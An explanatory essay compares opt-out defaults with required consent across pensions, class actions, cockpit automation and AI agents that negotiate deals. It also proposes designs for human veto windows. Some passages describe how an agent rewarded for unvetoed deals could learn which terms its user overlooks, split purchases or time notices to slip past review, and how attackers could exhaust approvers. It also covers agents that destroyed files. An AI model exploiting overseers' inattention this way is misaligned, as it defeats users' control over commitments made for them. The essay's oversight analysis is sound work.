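Three causes are plausible, and each would give a person's silence a different meaning. The first is effort, since keeping the default takes none. The second is endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), the published version of the pension study, concluded that some employees had treated the company's choices as investment advice. The third is endowment, where people regard the default as something they already have. Giving it up then feels like a loss, and most people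 mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

In Jachimowicz and colleagues' analysis, defaults that relied on endorsement or endowment had stronger effects, so making it easier to object will probably not remove the whole effect. Someone who stays silent because they take the default as a recommendation is relying on the proposer's judgement. That is fairly safe with an employer who has little to gain from a bad pension, but much less safe with a seller. A caterer's client, for example, may assume that the standard menu is what sensible clients order.

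Organ donation is a common example in lectures on defaults. The share of people who count as donors is in the high nineties in some countries where people must opt out, and far lower where they must sign up. But the high figure includes everyone who has not objected, so it measures how rarely people object, not how many would agree if a doctor asked.

These averages are less trustworthy if researchers left failed studies unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warn that such tests can mislead when results vary this much. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected a collection of more than 200 studies of nudges for unpublished results, and the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The collection mixes defaults with reminders, labels and other prompts, so the correction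 doesn't show that defaults fail. The pension result doesn't depend on the correction either, because it comes from the records of a whole company. Still, 0.68 is a poor forecast of the effect in any particular new setting.

White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, suggest that decision time accounts for some of the null and negative results for defaults. In their four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and the advantage was trivial or absent when people had longer.

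If so, a short objection window also helps the proposer by making even the people who read the proposal rely more on the default. A long window does not necessarily solve the problem, because a client with five days to object may spend only ten seconds on the menu. The pension members had months, and three-quarters of them still kept the default rate.

### Keeping quiet in a class action

American class actions apply both defaults to the same people, with money at stake. A few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. When the suit is mainly about money, the court has the other class members notified and gives them a deadline to exclude themselves. Anyone who does nothing is bound by the result and loses the right to sue on their own.

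In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a Kansas court could bind class members from other states who had not expressly signed up, as long as they had notice and a chance to leave. The case concerned interest on late gas royalty payments, and the average claim was about $100. Notices went out to roughly 33,000 royalty owners. Of these, 3,400 excluded themselves, and another 1,500 never received the notice and were left out of the class. The company argued that owners from other states had to sign up expressly, but the Court thought this requirement would defeat the point of suits made up of many small claims.

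Ten percent is unusually high. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller studied class actions from 1993 to 2003 and found that, on average, fewer than 1 percent of class members opted out.

Class members are nearly as passive when they have to act to be paid. Many consumer settlements pay only people who send in a claim form. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2019 that 9 percent of the people notified made a claim in the median settlement of this kind, and that the average weighted by the number notified was 4 percent. If both findings applied to one settlement, about 950 of every 1,000 people would give up their right to sue and receive nothing.

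Settlements of this kind treat silence as consent to giving up the right to sue and as refusal of the payment. Both defaults favour the defendant. It would be hard to claim that the 950 approved of the bargain, but many of them were probably behaving sensibly, since a person who is owed $20 has little reason to read a long legal notice and none to hire a lawyer. Some settlements send cheques to everyone the defendant can identify, so those people are paid even if they stay silent.

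### Two neighbouring levels of automation

Engineers considered the choice between the two rules long before lawyers or employers thought of applying it to software. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation while studying how people supervise remote machines. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) includes a version of it. At level 1 the person does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the machine only offers options. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and reports afterwards, if at all.

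Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. Level 5 is affirmative consent and level 6 is an objection window, with a machine making the proposal in both.

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper directly compared consent and exception in 2002. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets, under manual control, consent and exception. Some received computer advice that was always right and others received advice that was wrong 5 percent of the time, and none knew which kind they had.

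In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of such experiments, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) report that consent gave the highest performance, the best ratings of situation awareness (knowing what is going on) and the most trust, for up to four aircraft. The workload participants reported also depended on other conditions, such as the number of aircraft. This evidence is useful but limited. The experiment had twelve participants, and each saw few mistakes at a 5 percent error rate, so it can't give a precise estimate of how many bad proposals either rule lets through.

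Other experiments favour management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier work by Cummings and Mitchell in which operators scheduling tasks for several aircraft did better under this arrangement. When the machine needed their consent first, performance could drop sharply as the workload rose.

The two results are compatible. Consent requires a person to respond to every proposal, so a supervisor with many aircraft or a fast mission runs out of time and good proposals are delayed. The same review describes operators who handled up to twelve missiles that largely flew themselves, but it estimates a limit of about five aircraft for a mission against air defences. When the pace of that mission was slow, people performed well whatever help the machine gave them.

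During the war in Iraq, the American army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the system was operating under management by exception, meaning it would fire unless its operators vetoed the decision within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training on a very complex system.

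We can't tell from this how much the default was to blame. The same operators, reading the same wrong displays, might well have pressed a button to approve the launch. Cummings and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Dekker and Woods studied a looser form of management by exception, with no fixed deadline. They briefed working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The group then worked together to resolve incidents such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who stepped in early struggled to justify the disruption and added to their own workload. Those who waited had to take over as the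 situation worsened. A computer alarm did not remove the dilemma, because people typically set its threshold too early or too late.

A contract is easier to supervise in this respect. The client reads a draft that will not change before Friday, so she gains nothing by waiting for the situation to become clearer. If the caterer kept revising the menu until the deadline, the client would face the same problem as the controllers.

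### Approving without noticing

The case for consent assumes that people who must say yes will first check what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict. In some descents the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's computer carried out a sound instruction incorrectly.

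The pilots could have refused each proposed action but often failed to notice that anything was wrong, especially when short of time. They did worst when the computer carried out an instruction wrongly. They were most likely to miss conflicts in which the computer did more than they expected.

The experiment shows that approval can fail at the first step, noticing a problem, even when a trained professional has to give it. It doesn't show that consent is the worse rule, because it had no group working by exception.

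Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. They look at particular displays to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, so they are slow to notice anything else it does. For example, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots often don't check for this because they have no reason to expect it. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

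In a 1999 study that Olson describes, pilots whose system entered air traffic control's instructions into the aircraft's computers for them were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude higher than their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

The same could easily happen with a contract. A client who asked for lunch for forty on the 20th will check the number and the date, but she may sign without noticing a cancellation fee because she wasn't looking for one.

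Trust makes this worse, and people trust a machine more when it is usually right. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others in which people had to accept, reject or replace the plans that software proposed for simulated combat aircraft. The proposals were normally correct, and the operators got used to accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, the operators destroyed more objects that were not targets. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the same habit as "approval fatigue" among people who supervise current AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

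Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. Most wanted the machine to wait for their approval, chiefly because this kept them in control. When time was short, the workload was high, or the task mattered less, they moved towards management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the pilot objects. About 78 percent had been surprised by their automation at some point.

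The last of those conditions is a good reason to accept silence as approval. The other two are more worrying. A busy pilot has the strongest reason to hand over decisions but is also the least likely to notice in time that one needs a veto.

### When each rule does better

The choice of rule changes the outcome only when the person does not respond.

| What the person does | Approval required | Time-limited veto |
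|---|---|---|
| Checks the proposal and judges it correctly | Good proposals go ahead, bad ones stop | The same |
| Looks at it and misses the fault | It goes ahead | It goes ahead |
| Gives no response | Nothing happens | It goes ahead |

In the second row, a careless approval, the failure Olson and Sarter found, does as much damage as a missed veto. Requiring approval protects people who are away, asleep or too busy to answer, but gives little protection to those who approve out of habit.

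It also costs them the good proposals that they never got round to approving. Suppose that a share *b* of the unanswered proposals is bad. A bad one does harm *H* if it takes effect, and a good one is worth *G* if it does. For unanswered proposals, requiring approval is the better rule when

*b* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *G*, which is the same as *b* > *G* / (*G* + *H*).

Suppose an unwanted lunch would cost the client the full £800, and a lunch she wants is worth £50 more to her than its price. She should insist on signing if more than about one in 17 of the drafts she leaves unanswered is for an unwanted lunch. If she could cancel any lunch for £100, the threshold would rise to one in three, and it would make sense to let the caterer go ahead without her signature unless he was very unreliable.

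Automatic enrolment in a pension looks reasonable on this test because the harm is small. An employee who never wanted to join can leave, and the money already saved still belongs to them. Cummings and colleagues give a different case in which the machine should act unless somebody stops it, a nuclear reactor close to a dangerous state. An unnecessary shutdown wastes electricity, but failing to shut down could be a disaster.

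The formula leaves out the effort of responding to each proposal. A person who must decide on fifty proposals a day may start approving them all, including those that would otherwise have lapsed. The gain from requiring approval shrinks as the person approves more of these, and disappears once they approve everything.

The Patriot operators had the hardest version of the choice, because staying silent could get people killed under either rule. The system did not wait for approval, so an operator who hesitated let it fire on a friendly aircraft, but the same hesitation might have let a real missile through if approval had been required. The operators had only 15 seconds to decide, so better displays and more training would probably have helped them more than a different default.

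## Veto windows and signatures for deals negotiated by AI agents

Companies now offer AI agents that do much of what the caterer's client did for herself, such as comparing offers, haggling and placing orders. Most of these agents either ask the user before each important step or act on permission the user gave in advance.

### Asking first and permission in advance

Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on people's behalf, asks its user to confirm before it does anything with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon Web Services lets developers choose between a plain confirmation and handing the action back to a person who can change the details. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each action. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli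 and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, compares these systems. In each one, the agent waits for an explicit, recorded decision before it resumes.

Developers also try to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a person, based on how much damage each action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

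With payments, the user can sign beforehand. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on "mandates", statements that the user signs cryptographically. A user who is present signs for a specific basket of goods. A user who will be away signs a description of what the agent may buy, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent completes any purchase that fits. A bank or merchant can later prove what the user authorised, though the signature doesn't show that the user thought carefully about the limits.

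Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment that relied on advance permission alone. For one week, the company ran a marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude model representing both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 with no human input at any step (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*). The deals were between colleagues and averaged a little over $20, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger contracts between strangers.

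### A purchase the shopper can cancel

Amazon's Auto Buy commits a shopper who stays silent. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* gives the example of a shopper who tells Rufus, Amazon's shopping agent, to buy headphones when they are 30 percent off. The shopper confirms the price and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". If the price falls far enough, Rufus places the order, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before it ships. Amazon sends a notice after placing the order, and a request stays active for up to six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*.

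Amazon also offers the opposite default. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes Scheduled Actions, which can put items in a shopper's cart for review before checkout. Unlike with Auto Buy, the purchase doesn't go through if the shopper does nothing.

Auto Buy combines a signature with an objection window. Consent comes mostly from the signature, because the shopper has already chosen the product and the price, and Rufus doesn't negotiate. The window mainly protects people whose plans have changed. Someone who sets a request in May and buys headphones elsewhere in July may have forgotten the request by the time the order goes through in October, and then has a day to notice.

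A full human veto window would bind users to terms that an agent had negotiated and they had never seen, unless they objected in time. In Project Deal, users had not seen the terms, but they had no window in which to object. Auto Buy gives users a window, but only for terms they have already seen.

### How people answer approval prompts

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of their coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

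A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low objection rate, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one, and an official could run a similar test on a parliamentary committee's staff. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. It missed six that testers refused.

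The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Some of the decline over a session may also reflect a change in which testers were still responding, since hasty testers would reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with the automated check, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

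The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, and the user has usually just explained what they want. But the 39 percent doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch, because many of them may only have wanted something done differently.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents destroyed or leaked files, or could have. Problems with the user's review were among the causes in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. A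 few reports had both problems.

These reports are complaints and security findings, so we can't use them to estimate how often review fails. Failures of the software's safeguards contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and model mistakes to 168. More careful users would have prevented only some of the damage.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to give up reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of its coding agent's users have at some point switched off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. These users replaced affirmative consent to each action with advance permission, in some cases for almost everything.

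Experienced users still pay attention, however. Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners did but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved towards management by exception, as busy airline pilots do.

### From commands to contracts

The habit of approving requests should carry over to contracts, because it depends on how many requests people see and how rarely one is bad. A buyer who approves fifty ordinary purchases in a row is in much the same position as the testers. Uninformative notices are likely to be a problem for contracts too. A contract is easier to read than a computer command, but if the user sees only a summary, the quality of the review depends on who wrote the summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy"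 for what it would do. A buyer could easily treat an agent's account of a deal the same way.

Other findings are less likely to transfer. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous for nearly everyone, so an automated check can recognise it with little information about the user. But whether lunch for forty is a bad deal depends on how many guests the client still has. A check on contracts would need far more information about what the user wants, so we should not expect it to catch 89 percent of bad ones.

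Contracts also give people less chance to learn from mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that 83 percent of users noticed the damage at once, among cases where they could tell when users noticed. But a client may not discover a renewal clause until the second year's bill arrives, and by then the agent may have accepted the same clause in dozens of other contracts.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the overall result once at the end. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the system still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to respond less often.

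An agent could prepare contracts the same way, as drafts that are not binding until the user signs them in a batch. Unlike files, though, a deal may not stay available until the user decides, because the seller could find another buyer by the evening.

### A user without a staff

An individual can in some ways object more easily than a government or a parliament. A NATO member may fear isolation if it objects, and the European Parliament needs about 360 votes to do so, but a shopper can cancel an order alone and in private.

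Her difficulty comes earlier, in noticing the deal and judging it without the staff and lobbyists that governments and legislators rely on. An agent's deal is private, so no interest group sees it in time to complain. One objection is already enough, so lowering the threshold can't help her.

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new sessions for individual and team customers would use the automated check by default from 14 August unless they had chosen another setting. Large organisations kept the old default for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. A week's notice is reasonable because a user can reverse the change with a few keystrokes, but the extra time went to the customers with staff to read the announcement.

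A second agent could serve as the user's staff and read each deal before the deadline. The coding results are encouraging here because the automated check was far more attentive than the testers and did not become less so over time. An agent from a different company would be safer, since two agents built on the same model may overlook the same clause. The user would also have to tell the second agent what counts as a bad deal.

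An individual can't do a proposer much harm either. The European Commission has reason to avoid a public defeat, but a caterer who loses one client's lunch order loses only the profit on that order.

Suppose the caterer earns £100 on an honest lunch and could add a £20 fee, but would lose the order if the client noticed it. If she catches such fees 10 percent of the time during an objection window, he earns £120 in nine cases out of ten, or £108 on average, so he adds the fee. If she catches them 60 percent of the time when she has to sign, he earns only £48 on average, so he leaves it out. The figures are invented, but they show how the same caterer can make a worse offer under an objection window than when a signature is required.

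The user's own agent may also adapt. If it learns that its user always rejects cancellation fees, it can refuse them during negotiations, which is useful. But if its developer counts every deal the user doesn't veto in time as a success, the agent may learn which terms its user overlooks. It could then split a large purchase into several small ones or send notices when the user is busy, even if nobody intended this. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop, in which developers train models on the responses of tired overseers and so reinforce weak oversight.

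Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attacks designed to wear users out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Project Deal could not test these predictions because its participants had no chance to object.

### Three hundred deals a day

Employees in Project Deal had time to read their deals. Each was party to about five that week, as buyer or seller, and at five minutes per deal could have read them all in less than half an hour.

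A business that lets agents buy supplies, book transport and sell surplus stock could have many more deals to review. At 300 deals a day, reading each one for five minutes would take 25 hours. Someone with an hour could either read 12 deals properly or spend 12 seconds on each of the 300.

If a person reads 12 of the day's 300 deals, the other 288 all take effect under an objection window and all lapse under a signature rule. If 2 percent of the deals are bad, there are about six bad deals a day, and a random 12 will include one on only about one day in five. The person will do better by reading the deals with the most money at stake, but then nobody checks the small ones. Reading ten large deals and two chosen at random would help, because over a few months the person could use the random ones to estimate how many of the unread deals are bad.

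Neither a veto window nor a signature requirement relieves a person of this load. The load falls only if agents make fewer deals or the person authorises most of them as a group.

### When a signature is worth requiring

A simple model captures part of the trade-off between requiring a signature and allowing an objection window. Let *p* be the share of bad deals and *L* the loss if a bad one takes effect. A signature requirement stops a bad deal with probability *c*, and an objection window stops one with probability *s*. A good deal is worth *G*, but under a signature requirement it lapses with probability *l* because nobody signs it in time. Suppose nobody objects to a good deal during a window.

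Compared with a window, a signature requirement prevents an additional loss of *p* × (*c* − *s*) × *L* per deal, on average. It also sacrifices (1 − *p*) × *l* × *G* in good deals that lapse, and may take more of the user's time. If *R* is the cost of that extra time, a signature is worth requiring when

*p* × (*c* − *s*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *G* + *R*.

In a hypothetical example, 2 percent of deals are bad, a signature stops 60 percent of them and a window stops 10 percent. Ten percent of good deals lapse unsigned, and each good deal is worth $500. The left side is then 1 percent of *L*, and the lapsed good deals cost an average of $49 per proposed deal.

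If a bad deal loses $50,000, requiring a signature prevents an average loss of $500 per deal and costs $49, so it is worthwhile unless the extra review costs more than $451. If a bad deal loses $1,000, the signature prevents an average loss of only $10 per deal for the same $49. The two rules break even when a bad deal loses $4,900, or $5,400 if signing takes five extra minutes from someone whose time costs $60 an hour.

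The result depends heavily on whether people who have to sign also read the agreement. The table leaves out the cost of extra time and keeps *p* at 2 percent and *G* at $500.

| Assumption | Bad deals a signature stops (*c*) | Bad deals a window stops (*s*) | Good deals that lapse unsigned (*l*) | Loss above which a signature is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers mostly read | 60% | 10% | 10% | $4,900 |
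| Signers approve out of habit | 14% | 10% | 10% | $61,250 |
| The user reads 12 of 300 deals and ignores the rest | 98.4% | 2.4% | 96% | $24,500 |

The second row uses roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. If signers catch problems at that rate, even a $50,000 loss no longer justifies requiring a signature. This probably understates the value of signatures, because people who approve out of habit would also read fewer notices during a window, so *s* would fall too.

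In the third row, a signature requirement stops nearly every bad deal because it stops nearly every deal. The two rules differ in this case only in what happens to unanswered deals, so the break-even calculation for the caterer's client applies. It gives $24,500 here, however many deals go unanswered.

If requiring a signature on everything over $4,900 produces fifty requests a day, the people signing will start to approve out of habit, and the break-even loss will rise. A firm would do better to decide how many deals a person can read properly in a day and reserve signatures for the ones with the largest possible losses. The formula also assumes *p* is the same under both rules. If sellers offer worse terms when silence counts as approval, as the caterer with the hidden fee would, signatures become worth requiring at a lower loss.

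### Designing a human veto window

A veto window can make up for some of what a lone user lacks through its rules on who may object, how many objectors it takes, how long they have, how they learn of the deal and what an objection does.

On a shared account, any one of the people who will pay should be able to stop a deal. A user who expects to be away should be able to name someone else to object for them. If they name no one, silence should count as refusal until they return.

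The objection window should start when the user opens the notice for a particular deal. If it starts when the agent sends the notice, a user who never receives the email is treated as having consented. If the user never opens the notice, the deal should lapse after a fixed time. Silence then counts as consent only after the user has opened the notice. The EU's rule that the objection period for a delegated act starts on receipt is a weaker version of this protection.

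Starting the objection window when the user opens the notice still doesn't protect people who open it without reading it. Opening a list of forty deals should not start the window for all forty. The seller also has to wait longer to learn whether there is a deal, and may charge more for the uncertainty or sell to somebody else. For a perishable product or a price that changes hourly, a window that starts on opening may be impractical, and the user should set limits in advance instead.

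The notice should state what the user will owe, when the commitment ends, what it costs to leave, and where the terms depart from the user's instructions. The caterer's client would then see the cancellation fee. Software that reads the contract directly should write the notice, rather than the agent that negotiated the deal, for the same reason that Zhong and colleagues had the file system report what an agent's commands had changed.

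An objection before the deal takes effect should cost nothing. A right to cancel afterwards also helps, because it lets the seller begin at once and reduces the loss from a bad deal. But it is another objection window, so it works only if the user notices the problem before it closes. If a bad deal loses $50,000, or $500 when the user cancels within 30 days, the user would have to catch more than nine in ten bad deals in that time to bring the average loss below $4,900. A right to cancel works much better for headphones that a warehouse has not yet shipped than for a lunch, or for a shipment that a haulier has already collected.

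Silence should count as refusal for large or irreversible deals. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, Singapore's official guidance for agents recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour by the agent, and at boundaries the user has set.

Finally, the provider can test whether an objection window works for a particular person. With the user's agreement, it could occasionally include an invented deal with an obvious fault, as Anthropic's study did with commands, and make sure the deal never takes effect. Even four tests would help. Someone who catches 60 percent of bad deals would miss all four less than 3 percent of the time, so a person who misses all four should probably have fewer deals to review, with silence counting as refusal.

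Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A veto window could similarly switch to requiring signatures after several objections or missed tests. The tests have limits, since obvious faults are easier to spot than real ones, and each test uses some of the attention it is meant to measure.

### Speed and attention

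Supporters of veto windows can rightly argue that requiring signatures lets good offers expire while people are asleep or in meetings. But a strict veto window is not fast either. If a deal takes effect only after 24 hours without an objection, the seller waits 24 hours, while an attentive buyer could have signed in one minute. The window does give the seller a date by which the deal will be settled, which is also the main advantage of tacit acceptance in shipping.

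A deal moves faster if it binds at once and the user can cancel later, or if the user has signed limits beforehand. According to Modern Retail, Auto Buy is meant to keep shoppers from missing limited-time discounts. It can do so because the shopper ticked the box weeks earlier, and the 24-hour cancellation window starts only after Rufus has placed the order.

A better argument for veto windows is that people can spend the same hour on the few deals that seem odd instead of approving everything out of habit. But this works only if something draws attention to the odd deals. If users get 300 identical notices, they have to find the odd deals themselves. Limits the user signs in advance can sort deals at least as well, because the agent has to come back only when an offer falls outside them.

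Windows also let a provider shift blame. If a bad deal goes through, the provider can show that it sent a notice and the user did not object, though this proves only that the user did nothing for a day. The user's earlier agreement to the window may be equally weak evidence of consent if it was one clause in the terms accepted when installing the agent. Under the rule in *Felthouse*, an outsider can't impose a silence clause, but a provider can put one into its terms of service and get most users to accept it unread. Having users set the maximum price, the types of purchase and the length of the window separately would make that first agreement more informative. They would need to repeat these choices from time to time, since an Auto Buy request can last up to six months, long enough for a user to forget about it.
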